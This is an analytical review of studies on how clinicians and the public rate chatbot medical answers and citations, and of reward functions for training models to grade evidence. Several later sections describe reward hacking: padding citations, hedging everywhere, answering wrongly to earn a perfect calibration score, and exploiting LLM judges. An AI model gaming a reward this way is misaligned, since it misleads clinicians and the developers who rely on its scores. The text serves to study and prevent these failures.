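Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026), in *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, had five physicians at Soroka University Medical Center rate answers to 50 dilemmas from their own practice. The physicians came from five fields, including internal medicine and obstetric anaesthesia, and had no formal training with language models. There were two stages:

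1. Each physician put five dilemmas to GPT-4o, GPT-o1 (an OpenAI model that reasons before answering) and OpenEvidence, with up to ten questions per dilemma, and then rated the final answers.
2. Each physician submitted five new dilemmas and received four answers to each, one from each model and one from a human researcher who had searched the literature by hand. All the answers had a similar layout, length and style, and the physicians didn't know who had written them.

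The physicians rated each answer from 1 to 5 on eight points, such as reliability and clarity. The research team separately looked up the 1,755 citations.

| Source of the answers | Answers | Citations | Citations that don't exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50 | 361 | About 3% (calculated from the other figures) |
| GPT-o1 | 50 | 441 | 65% |
| OpenEvidence | 50 | 542 | 0% |
| Human researchers | 25 | 411 | 0% |

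The median rating was 4 in both stages. Satisfaction correlated only weakly and inconsistently with citation quality, including relevance. Raters did not mark GPT-o1 down for its many fabricated references or rate OpenEvidence higher for having none.

Ben Shitrit and colleagues suggest that this is automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output uncritically. A simpler explanation is that the physicians didn't look up the references, although the paper doesn't report whether they did. The answers averaged ten citations, so at two minutes each, just confirming that they exist would take 20 minutes per answer. The physicians also had less reason to check than they would in practice, because the ethics board did not allow them to base treatment on the answers.

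The study is too small to show that citation quality has no effect on physicians' ratings. All five raters worked at one hospital, and most of their scores were close together. In the second stage, the middle half of the overall scores lay between 3.5 and 4.0, leaving little variation to explain. The team calculated that the study could reliably detect a difference of about half a point if ratings varied widely, so it could have missed a smaller drop in scores from bad references.

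The citation measures were also crude. When a reference was real, its details were nearly always right, so accuracy could hardly correlate with anything. The researchers judged relevance as yes or no, and only for references that existed. An answer with nine fabricated references and one relevant paper would therefore score 100 percent for relevance. None of the measures covered the strength of evidence. (Several of the authors work for the study's sponsor, but a researcher who had not collected the data did the analysis.)

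These physicians were about equally satisfied with the models' answers in both stages, even though the answers had about 15 citations each in the second stage and only three or four in the first. This is weak evidence that the physicians didn't simply reward long reference lists, because the two stages used different questions and procedures.

### Votes for answers with more citations

Members of the public seem to prefer more citations. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes on a website where users asked a question, saw answers from two anonymous chatbots with web search, and picked the better one. The questions covered many subjects, including health.

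Miroyan and colleagues analysed the votes with the formula that developers commonly use to fit a reward model. They added terms for features such as length, and each coefficient measures how much its feature raises an answer's score. The last column converts each coefficient into the chance that an answer wins if it is one unit (presumably a standard deviation) ahead on that feature and otherwise equal.

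| Feature | Coefficient | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.285 | 57% |
| Citations irrelevant to the claim | 0.273 | 57% |
| Citations that contradict the claim | Not significant | – |

Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones. This comparison uses only about 800 conversations, because the team had to download the cited pages and have a language model label every claim-source pair. That sample is probably too small to rule out a modest preference for supporting citations. The model's labelling errors would also make the two kinds of citation look more alike than they are.

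Some "irrelevant" citations were attached to claims that differed only subtly from the source, and a user could miss the difference even after opening the page. The analysis is also correlational, and answers with more citations may be better in other ways, such as covering more of the question. Models that reason before answering cited fewer sources than comparable models but generally won more often, so citation count alone did not determine which answers raters preferred.

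### Trust in irrelevant citations

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that separated the effect of citations from the quality of the answer. In it, 303 people each asked ChatGPT ten questions and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The software added citations only after ChatGPT had written the answer, so they couldn't have improved the text. Participants saw zero, one or five citations. The links led either to pages that Google returned for the answer or to pages chosen at random from other people's questions.

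One citation raised average trust from 7.73 to 8.10. With five citations it was 8.17, which was not significantly higher than with one. Users in Miroyan and colleagues' study may have cared more about the number of citations because they saw two answers side by side, as raters usually do when producing preference labels.

Ding and colleagues say that trust rose even when the citations were random, but their regression doesn't clearly show this. In it, trust was 0.39 points higher for answers with relevant citations than for answers with none, and 0.27 points higher than for answers with random citations. Random citations therefore raised trust by only about 0.1 points, which could easily be chance, since each of the two estimates has a standard error of about 0.09.

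The website's design gives a better reason to think that relevance hardly mattered. Each citation appeared as a number, and participants saw its web address only if they hovered over it. They did so for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or just under 10 percent. In the other 90 percent, a random citation looked the same as a relevant one, so most of the gap between them probably came from chance differences between the groups. The effect of having any citation at all is more believable.

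Raters who did check the citations seem to have discounted random ones. Their average trust in answers with random citations was 7.55, not significantly different from the average for answers with no citation. But people who check citations may be more suspicious to begin with.

### Whether trust follows accuracy

Clinicians also respond strongly to visible sources. Adams, Marx and colleagues ran a randomized trial, cited by Vladika and colleagues, in which 356 clinicians gave 7,476 trust ratings (*Atomic fact-checking increases clinician trust in large language model recommendations for oncology decision support*, 2026). Splitting a treatment recommendation into single claims, each with a link to a guideline, raised the share of clinicians who expressed trust from 26.9 to 66.5 percent. The effect was 0.94 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 to 0.50 for more traditional ways of explaining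 a recommendation.

The trial's abstract gives no result for accuracy. To show that clinicians trusted correct recommendations more than incorrect ones, the trial would need to report trust separately for each. If the links raised trust equally for both, they would have made clinicians more confident without helping them tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

Such links can also be wrong. When Vladika and colleagues used GPT-4o to pick the guideline passage that best matched each claim, its first choice was correct 75 percent of the time. Their checker also missed about half of the false statements in most tests, and a clinician would see those statements looking as well sourced as the others.

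In *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026), thirty urologists compared ChatGPT with UroBot, a chatbot that shows the relevant source text next to its answer. They preferred UroBot and judged more of its recommendations correct (73 percent compared with 50). The study can't separate accuracy from trust, because the visible sources may have influenced the urologists' judgments of correctness as well as their preference.

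Physicians can find a description of rigorous methods convincing without absorbing its content. In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (Hussain, 2024), physicians saw predictions from a machine-learning model alongside results from a simulated trial. They rated the model as more reliable after reading how its developers had validated it, but most could not describe the validation afterwards. A chatbot's phrase "high-certainty evidence from randomized trials" might have a similar effect.

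### How doctors say they check

Super and colleagues interviewed 15 primary care physicians in the United States and the Netherlands, who said they checked chatbot answers by rereading them, comparing them with what they knew, asking follow-up questions, and looking at where the information came from. One had looked up a rare diagnosis in his guidebook and found that the chatbot was right.

Most of these checks don't involve reading the cited paper. The doctor who valued not having to search PubMed also said of judging an answer, "you have to use your own gut to see that." Another uses Perplexity because it lists its sources, and he becomes suspicious when he sees one he considers unreliable. That is a sensible way to reject bad websites, but a paper in a good journal may still not support the claim, or may provide only weak evidence for it. Asking the chatbot again doesn't help much if it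 repeats the same mistake.

Clinicians in acute care gave similar accounts in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*. One nurse trusted AI only "50%" and still went through the reasoning personally. Going through the reasoning can catch advice that doesn't suit the patient, but not a missing trial.

These are clinicians' own accounts of what they do, and nobody checked them through observation. Five of the 15 primary care physicians had a significant IT role or specialized IT knowledge, so they may be more careful than most. Paid raters could be more thorough if their instructions require it and they have enough time per answer, or less thorough because no patient depends on their choice.

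### What a reward model learns from these labels

Labels from raters who don't check would do little harm if those raters chose at random, because developers could simply collect more labels. The trouble starts when they lean towards the wrong answer. Suppose answer A says "strong evidence shows" and cites six papers, while answer B says "a few trials suggest" and cites two, and B is right. A share c of raters check the sources and choose B. The others choose A with probability p, so A wins this often:

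P(A wins) = (1 − c) × p

If 10 percent of raters check the sources and choose B, and the others choose A 60 percent of the time, A wins 54 percent of comparisons. The reward model then learns to score A about 0.16 points higher than B. More labels would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the order. If the raters who didn't check had chosen at random, A would have won only 45 percent of the time. With the 60 percent preference for A, B would win only if more than one in six raters checked. The 10 percent is close to the share of answers that Ding and colleagues' participants checked, but the 60 percent is an assumption.

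Reinforcement learning could make this worse, because the chatbot would learn whatever raises its score most easily. A loosely related paper is easier to find than one that supports the claim, which may not exist. If raters don't look up references, even a fabricated one can earn the same reward. Answers could also score higher for looking well researched, such as by having a citation after every sentence or naming famous journals.

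It is unclear how many citations a chatbot would add to please raters. Miroyan and colleagues estimated their coefficients from ordinary answers, and users might well dislike an answer with 40 citations. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that developers could combine a model of human preferences with objective measures, such as whether citations match their claims. Rewards computed without human raters would avoid the raters' biases, but they have other problems.

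There is less evidence that raters reward a confident tone, since none of these studies changed only the stated strength of the evidence. The closest is the earlier experiment that Yun and colleagues used as their human comparison. In it, experts rated treatments slightly more favourably when the abstract contained spin. Some raters may instead prefer hedged answers because they sound careful. A chatbot trained with a reward model based on their labels would learn to hedge everywhere, and so would understate strong evidence.

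### What experts may know without reading

Experts may not need to open a paper to notice that a claim about the strength of its evidence is wrong. A specialist who knows the large vitamin D trials would immediately reject the statement "strong evidence shows that vitamin D supplements prevent cancer." If specialists can do this reliably, their labels could be cheap and accurate, and the share of raters who open the sources would matter much less.

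Ben Shitrit and colleagues' results don't rule this out. Their physicians chose dilemmas for which they needed to consult the literature, so they couldn't have answered the questions from memory. Even so, in the second stage they rated the human answers higher for reliability, new information and clarity. They may have noticed real differences in quality, although none of the three results would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for testing eight items.

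According to the review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, more experienced clinicians tend to trust AI advice less than junior ones, but individual clinicians often can't reliably tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians solved six fictitious cases with optional help from ChatGPT. Those whose version contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower, despite 20 hours of training in using AI.

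Both sources concern clinical decisions, and judging the strength of evidence may be easier or harder than making those decisions. A specialist can remember that a treatment has only been tested in small trials without having to solve a case. But that memory can be out of date, and even trained reviewers who have all the studies often disagree about the grade. Experts are probably much better at noticing that "strong" should be "very weak" than at choosing between "moderate" and "low".

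Researchers could settle much of this with an experiment. They could take claims with recent, carefully checked reference grades and write two answers to each question, differing only in the stated strength of evidence. Specialists and generalists would choose between the answers, some without opening the sources and others after reading a systematic review. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial with a similar feature, in which three of the six ChatGPT recommendations contained deliberate errors.

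The stronger wording would have to be correct for half of the claims, so that a rater who always preferred the cautious answer couldn't get a perfect score without knowing the evidence. The researchers should also vary the number of citations and include some claims whose evidence grade has recently changed. If specialists who didn't open the sources chose the correct wording nearly as often as those who had read the review, and extra citations didn't sway them, developers could reasonably trust the labels they gave without checking. If they chose "strong evidence" about equally often whether it was right or wrong, their labels would be useless for teaching a chatbot to grade evidence.

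## Rewarding models for grading evidence correctly

Developers who don't trust raters' preferences can compute a reward with a program or an LLM judge instead. Several teams have built such rewards for medical or research answers, and some depend on the quality or use of evidence. None of the four described below compares the stated strength of the evidence with a correct grade.

### What existing rewards check

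Lu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Med-R3*, train models to search the medical literature while reasoning about exam questions and rare diseases. The second of their three training stages includes a reward for the quality of the documents that the model retrieves. Another language model, such as DeepSeek-V3, assigns each document an evidence level e from 1 (most credible) to 6. For D documents, the reward is the average of 7 minus the level:

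quality = (1/D) × Σ (7 − eⱼ)

Three documents at levels 1, 1 and 4 get 6, 6 and 3 points, so the quality score is their average, 5. The score is the same whether the answer contains "strong evidence", "very uncertain evidence", or no mention of the evidence at all. Training then rescales the score and adds rewards for format, a correct answer, and drawing on the retrieved documents.

Averaging also rewards a model for leaving out lower-level evidence. Removing the level 4 document raises the score from 5 to 6, even if it was the only study with a contrary result. For a question about vitamin D and cancer, a level 1 review of vitamin D and fractures scores higher than a level 2 trial that counted cancers. The other parts of the reward probably limit this, because an irrelevant review seldom helps with the answer, and Lu and colleagues leave the quality score out of the last stage. Their reward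 may well teach a model to look for better kinds of study, but it can't teach the model to describe what those studies show together.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FaithMed*, come closer by rewarding single reasoning steps for how the model handles evidence. Clinicians helped to write yes-or-no criteria for five parts of evidence-based medicine: Ask, Acquire, Appraise, Apply and Assess. The team started with 26 criteria, merged those that overlapped, removed those that nearly every answer met or failed, and ended up with 15. During training, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite judges which of the relevant criteria each step meets. The scores for Appraise nearly doubled:

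| Model | Appraise, before | Appraise, after | Assess, before | Assess, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 23.5 | 44.9 | 6.6 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 26.1 | 48.5 | 9.0 | 19.1 |

Leaving the Appraise criteria out of the reward lowered the smaller model's Appraise score by 9.35 points, so those criteria account for at least part of the gain. The smaller model also answered 47.8 percent of medical questions correctly, compared with 41.0 percent for a version trained only on whether the final answer was right. For the larger model, the figures were 61.2 and 56.5 percent.

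As written, the three "Appraise" criteria require the model to report the cited passages accurately, point out conflicts between them, and say so when they don't address what it searched for. This is narrower than grading evidence. The criteria don't cover the studies' design, size or confidence intervals, so a model could score 100 on Appraise while treating a trial with 20 patients like one with 20,000.

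The criterion closest to stated strength is "uncertainty calibration", which belongs to Assess. A step passes if it includes at least one explicit hedge whenever the evidence is weak, and fails if it includes none. One hedge is enough whether certainty is low or very low. The criterion doesn't cover strong evidence, so a judge that applied it literally would fail a rightly confident answer. A model could learn from this to put "limited data suggest" into every answer. Zhang, Sun and colleagues warn that models may learn to satisfy the criteria without fully eliminating unsupported claims.

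A reward for citations can miss overstatement too. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write research reports on general and scientific topics. Half of the reward comes from criteria written for each question, and a fifth comes from citations. For citations, a judge rates each claim as fully supported (1), partially supported (0.5) or unsupported (0), and checks whether the cited text is relevant. An F₁ score combines the two ratings.

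Under the judge's instructions, a statement is fully supported if "most information in the statement" has support. If a chatbot writes "strong evidence shows that vitamin D reduces the risk of cancer" and cites one favourable trial, the trial supports everything except "strong evidence shows". The judge could reasonably give full marks, or it might choose "partially supported", since the instructions also call for the statement and the source to be almost identical. That would lower the claim's score from 1 to 0.67, but in an answer with eight claims, the total reward would fall by only 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1.

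An uncited conclusion can score even higher. The judge decides whether a sentence without a citation needs one, and its instructions exempt summaries of claims that already have citations. "Overall, the evidence is strong" could therefore earn full marks without a source. The question-specific criteria might penalize this, but only if one of them covers the certainty of the evidence.

*GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for correctly judging whether the retrieved passages are sufficient to answer the question. The researchers know the right label because they construct the cases. Half of the cases include the supporting passage, and the other half have a distracting passage in its place. A response in the right format earns 0.5 points, and the right decision earns another point. A model that correctly calls the evidence sufficient earns more for quoting the key passage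 and answering the question.

"Sufficient" here means only that the passages contain the answer, so a single badly run trial would count as sufficient evidence. The rewards also favour answering "sufficient". If the extra reward for quoting and answering averages one point, a correct "sufficient" receives 2.5 points in total and a correct "insufficient" receives 1.5, while a wrong decision receives 0.5 either way. A model would then maximise its expected reward by answering "sufficient" whenever it estimated more than a one-in-three chance that the passages were sufficient. An evidence-grading reward would have the same flaw if it gave more points for a correct "high" than for a correct "low".

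### Scoring the stated grade

The simplest reward that tests stated strength gives the model one point if its grade matches the reference grade and nothing otherwise. But *SanSi* (2026), which describes a model that chooses among fixed options, explains that this kind of reward trains the answer and not the probability. The expected reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on one option, even when there is good reason to be unsure. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that models trained this way will be overconfident. Overconfidence matters for evidence grades because trained raters often differ by one level.

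A better reward asks for a probability for each of the four GRADE levels and scores them with a proper scoring rule, under which a model does best on average by stating the true probabilities. The best-known example is the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities and the outcome:

Brier = Σ (pₖ − dₖ)²

Here pₖ is the model's probability for grade k, and dₖ is 1 for the reference grade and 0 for the other three. The score ranges from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst), so the reward is the negative of the score.

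Suppose a model gives a claim a 10 percent chance of being high, 60 percent moderate, 20 percent low and 10 percent very low. If the reference grade is moderate, the score is:

0.1² + (0.6 − 1)² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.22

| Reference grade | Score for the spread of probabilities | Score for 100 percent on moderate |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1.22 | 2 |
| Moderate | 0.22 | 0 |
| Low | 1.02 | 2 |
| Very low | 1.22 | 2 |

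If the model's probabilities are accurate, the spread has an expected score of 0.58, compared with 0.80 for complete confidence in "moderate". A reward for exact matches would treat these two answers alike, since "moderate" is the top choice in both. The algebra behind this is short. If πₖ is the true probability of each grade, then:

expected Brier = Σ (pₖ − πₖ)² + Σ πₖ(1 − πₖ)

The model can't change the second sum. The first is zero only when every stated probability equals the true one.

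The Brier score ignores the order of the grades. If the reference grade is high, complete confidence in either "moderate" or "very low" scores 2. The ranked probability score accounts for the order. It takes the model's probabilities that the grade is above very low, above low and above moderate, compares each with the truth (1 or 0), and adds the squared differences. In the same example, "moderate" scores 1 and "very low" scores 3. This rule is also proper, and it suits GRADE better because GRADE's levels are ordered.

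The probabilities can come straight from the model. *ConfTuner* (2025) uses the Brier score to train the probabilities that a model assigns to confidence levels from 0 to 100. A developer could do the same with four grades. When the reference grade is known, *Narrow Decision Models* recommends training on the scoring rule directly, because this has the same optimum as reinforcement learning but avoids the random variation from sampling.

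Reinforcement learning makes more sense if the model has to search, read and write a whole answer before it grades anything. The model then picks a grade at random according to its own probabilities. If the grade is right, the reward is 1 minus the probability the model gave it. If the grade is wrong, the reward is the negative of that probability. In the example, a correct "moderate" gets 0.4 and a wrong "low" gets -0.2. On average, this moves the model in the same direction as direct training on the Brier score. *SanSi* compares the two methods in three pairs of training runs on tasks outside medicine. Accuracy differed by less than one percentage point in each pair, and reinforcement learning gave a slightly smaller gap between confidence and accuracy every time.

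The reward also has to apply to the words the reader sees. A chatbot could assign 70 percent probability to "low" in a hidden field and still write "strong evidence shows". To prevent this, software could turn the grade into GRADE's standard wording, so that "low" always becomes "may". Alternatively, a judge could infer the grade from the finished sentence, although it would make mistakes of its own.

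### Paying for the conclusion as well

Rewarding only the evidence grade leaves out whether the chatbot's conclusion is right, and a grade is meaningless without the finding it applies to. A developer could state the finding in the question and ask only for its grade. If the model has to supply the finding itself, the reward also needs to depend on whether that finding is correct.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combine the two for models that give an answer and a single probability q that it is correct. With c equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

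reward = c − (q − c)²

They tested it on questions that come with paragraphs of text, after removing one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the examples. Training on correctness alone left an average gap of 0.37 between confidence and accuracy. The combined reward cut this to 0.03, with almost the same accuracy (62.1 percent compared with 63.0). On six other sets of questions, the gap was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after training on correctness alone and 0.40 before any training, so calibration carried over only partly to new subjects. They didn't test evidence grades. They measured confidence in an answer, which differs from certainty of evidence because a model can be 95 percent sure that the evidence for a treatment has very low certainty.

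In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show that the scoring rule can fail without the extra point for correctness. A model could give a wrong answer, state a probability of 0 that it is correct, and get a perfect Brier score. They call this confidence reward hacking and report that it can occur in practical datasets.

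Suppose a model has a 60 percent chance of getting the finding right. With the Brier score alone, an honest attempt has an expected reward of −0.24, while a deliberate error earns 0. Adding a point for a correct answer raises the honest attempt's expected reward to 0.36 and leaves the deliberate error at 0. In general, an honest attempt with probability p of success has an expected combined reward of p², so an answer that is more likely to be correct always has a higher expected reward.

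If the developer counts the Brier part twice, an honest attempt earns 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is below one half, so a deliberate error again earns more. According to Tan and colleagues, the Brier part is safe only if it is weighted no more heavily than correctness. A logarithmic penalty, another proper scoring rule, isn't safe even at equal weight, because it has no upper limit.

### Published grades as the answer key

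All of these formulas need a correct grade to compare with. The obvious sources are Cochrane's summary tables and guidelines, where experts have already graded the evidence for specific outcomes, but these grades have several problems as an answer key.

Published grades don't cover many of the questions that patients ask. Reviewers grade the outcomes that they consider important, usually for treatments that somebody has tested. A patient may instead ask whether a supplement is sensible with three other medicines and a kidney problem, and that question probably has no published grade. A missing grade doesn't mean "very low", so a developer should leave such questions out of the answer key. The model would then learn from questions that reviewers have written a lot about, and it may grade evidence less reliably on the rest.

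Developers who combine sources to widen coverage can easily end up with an answer key in which one label has several meanings. In Tayebi Arasteh's conversion table, "moderate" can stand for a B grade from the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force, a recommendation that another panel based on "sufficient" evidence, that panel's advice against a service, given without a stated strength, a single trial with a good automated rating, or an overturned practice that once seemed moderately well supported. A model rewarded for matching these labels might learn to recognize the source of a claim instead of the quality of its evidence.

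Grades also go out of date. A model with access to the vitamin D trials published since Cochrane's review might reasonably answer that supplements probably make little or no difference to cancer deaths, and lose reward for not matching Cochrane's older grade. The fairest solution is to give the model only the trials that the reviewers had and to state the date of their search, which also takes less work than updating the review.

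*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has a good system for recording evidence. The Chinese-language test has 1,536 items and 6,411 scoring criteria. Each criterion that makes a medical claim points to a passage in a particular version of a guideline, consensus statement or textbook. The type of source, the certainty of evidence as the source reports it, and the strength of the recommendation are stored in three separate fields. No software infers one field from another, so a strong recommendation can't accidentally become "strong evidence". When a guideline changes, the team can find the criteria that depend on it, although they haven't yet tried this across successive versions.

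The benchmark doesn't produce a score for grading evidence. Its automated judge checks whether the strength of a conclusion fits the certainty of the evidence, but this isn't one of the six stages scored for real cases. The benchmark does penalize some overstatement, because presenting conditional evidence as a definite diagnosis counts as a critical error, and an answer with any critical error earns no points.

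The results also suggest how much models may have memorized. All ten models answered between 311 and 318 of the 319 multiple-choice questions about guideline recommendations correctly. On real laboratory reports, they earned an average of only 17 percent of the points for matching the case to the relevant evidence, partly because an answer had to name its source, which the prompt didn't ask for. Even so, the models have clearly learned the contents of guidelines. Those contents include published grades, so a model could earn a reward for grading evidence by recalling "moderate" from an abstract, which wouldn't help it with a question that nobody has graded.

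Reviews published after the model's training data ends would make a fairer test. A developer could also alter the evidence, much as Zhao, Zhu and colleagues do when they remove a supporting passage. For example, the interval for new cancers in the vitamin D table could change from 0.93–1.06 to 0.60–1.65. A model that judges the evidence should lower its grade for imprecision, whereas one that has memorized the review would still answer "high". Altered tables don't always have an exact correct grade, but the direction in which the grade should change is clear, and a developer can produce thousands of them without raters.

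Review bodies also disagree, as they did about vitamin D and new cancers. Zhao, Yang and colleagues have independent experts settle unresolved conflicts between guidelines, which gives each item one answer but hides the dispute from a model trained on it. A scoring rule can instead use both grades. If half of the sources rate the evidence "high" and half "moderate", a model that gives each grade 50 percent has a Brier score of 0.5 whichever grade it is scored against, while a model that always gives the same grade 100 percent averages 1 (lower is better). Both grades should be used only when the bodies differ in judgment. If one body overlooked a trial, its grade should be removed from the answer key.

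### Does an official grade bring back deference?

An official evidence grade is a panel's opinion, so rewarding models for matching it still rewards agreement with current opinion, which an evidence-grading reward was supposed to avoid. If panels tend to overrate the evidence in their own specialty, a model trained on their grades will learn to overrate it too. A model would also lose reward for pointing out a serious flaw in a trial before the panel noticed it.

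A developer who copies a guideline's evidence grades still defers less to the panel than one who copies its recommendations. A guideline can recommend a treatment that has little evidence behind it, as with compression stockings after a stroke, and a careful grade would reflect that. The difference disappears if the panel never rated the evidence separately, or if the developer infers the grade from how firmly the guideline is worded.

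A developer can further reduce a model's deference to published grades by rewarding the reasons it gives for a grade. Cochrane's tables include the reviewers' reasons for lowering a rating, such as a wide confidence interval or many dropouts. A model that reads the trials and finds the same faults has done more than repeat the grade. If it reports an additional fault, a rater can check that fault in the trial report, which takes far less time than regrading all the evidence.

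The developer could also check grades against later trials, which doesn't depend on any panel's opinion. This would involve giving a model the evidence available up to some year, collecting its grades, and counting how often larger trials later overturned the conclusions it graded high, moderate and low. This would be a poor everyday reward because results can take a decade and the model may have learned the later results in training. It would work better as an occasional test of the answer key.

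### How judge errors add up

Even with a perfect key, the reward may depend on a judge to decide whether sources support the chatbot's statements or which grade its wording implies. Suppose the judge is right about 88 percent of statements, which is how often GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' majority in the SourceCheckup preprint. If its errors are independent, the chance that it judges all eight statements in an answer correctly is:

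0.88⁸ ≈ 0.36

So the judge would misjudge at least one statement in almost two thirds of such answers. These errors harm training less than that figure suggests. The table compares two ways of turning the judge's verdicts into a reward, using two answers with eight statements each. The sources support all eight statements in one answer and only seven in the other.

| Reward | Fully supported answer | Answer with one unsupported statement |
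|---|---|---|
| One point per statement that the judge accepts | Scores higher in 59% of comparisons | Scores higher in 16% (the other 25% are ties) |
| One point only if the judge accepts all eight | Earns the point 36% of the time | Earns the point 5% of the time |

Both rewards favour the better answer on average. Training uses many thousands of comparisons, so random errors mostly make it slower and more expensive. The all-or-nothing reward has the extra disadvantage of favouring short answers. A fully supported answer with only two statements would earn the point 77 percent of the time, so a model could more than double its reward by leaving out six accurate statements.

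This kind of averaging fails if the judge's errors are related to anything the model can change, and in practice they often are. The automated judge used by Zhao, Yang and colleagues agreed well overall with the majority of three physicians, with a kappa of 0.86. Agreement was lowest, at 0.70, for applying evidence to the patient, which is one of the skills that matter most for grading. The physicians also had trouble agreeing on this skill, with kappas between 0.48 and 0.69 when the team compared each of them with the others.

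Answer length also affects scores, and a model can easily change it. When Zhao, Yang and colleagues asked two models for concise, normal or detailed answers, scores rose by about 0.058 for every 1,000 extra characters. That isn't trivial, given that the best model scored 0.447 on real cases. The longer answers may have scored higher because they contained more of what the criteria required. But training a model on such a score would encourage longer answers whether or not the reader needed them.

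A judge's most damaging errors are about the stated strength of the evidence. Suppose a judge accepts 90 percent of accurate statements but also 90 percent of those that wrongly say "strong". The model then loses no reward by overstating the evidence. If any other part of the reward favours confident answers even slightly, training will push the model towards writing "strong evidence shows".

High overall accuracy can hide this problem. If 5 percent of all statements overstate the evidence and the judge misses every one of them, it can still be right 95 percent of the time. A developer needs to measure the judge's accuracy separately on statements about the strength of evidence, and to repeat the measurement during training, since the model may be writing sentences unlike those in the original test.

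### Ways to game the reward

Training makes behaviors that earn more reward more common, and grading evidence well is only one way to earn reward, so all of this can happen without the model intending to cheat.

Always answering "low" is probably the easiest way for a model to earn reward without reading the evidence. Nearly half of the grades in the corpus that Tayebi Arasteh used were "low", so a reward for exact matches would credit that answer almost half the time. A proper scoring rule penalizes complete confidence in "low" when it is wrong, but the model can still learn how common each grade is and state those same percentages for every claim. Its probabilities would be accurate on average but wouldn't help a reader judge any particular treatment. To detect this, the developer can subtract the score that these fixed percentages would earn from the model's score and check whether the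 model did any better.

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues balance their sufficient and insufficient cases so the model can't do well by always making the same decision. A developer could also train on equal numbers of all four grades, but the model would then learn that a quarter of claims are graded "high". If strong evidence is rarer than that among real questions, the model will give that grade too often until the developer adjusts its probabilities using a realistic sample.

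Any reward for evidence levels risks encouraging models to cite reviews regardless of fit. A grader can address this by checking the steps in order and giving no further reward after the first failure. A cited review would get no credit for its design unless it existed and addressed the right treatment and outcome. GRACE already works roughly this way, giving no reward to a response with the wrong format and no content reward to one that makes the wrong decision about the evidence. The checks still have to be accurate, because a judge that accepts a fracture review for a claim about cancer would still reward irrelevant citations.

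Vaguer claims are harder to prevent. Almost any paper on vitamin D and cancer could be cited to support "Vitamin D may play a role in cancer". The sentence doesn't name an outcome, so there is no reference grade to compare it with. A chatbot that chooses its own claims could drift towards such sentences and score well on support while becoming less useful. To prevent this, the developer can specify the treatment, comparison and outcome in the question and require a grade for that combination.

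If the chatbot still doesn't give a grade, the developer can score it as though it had given each level 25 percent, which always produces a Brier score of 0.75. A model that gives accurate probabilities will do at least this well on average, and better if those probabilities aren't all 25 percent, so it gains nothing by avoiding the question. This works only for claims the developer asks about, so the rest of the answer could still become vaguer.

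To find out whether the model has started to exploit the judge, people can periodically grade a small random sample of its answers without seeing the judge's scores. If the judge's scores keep rising while the human scores stay level, the model is getting better at satisfying the judge but not at describing the evidence.
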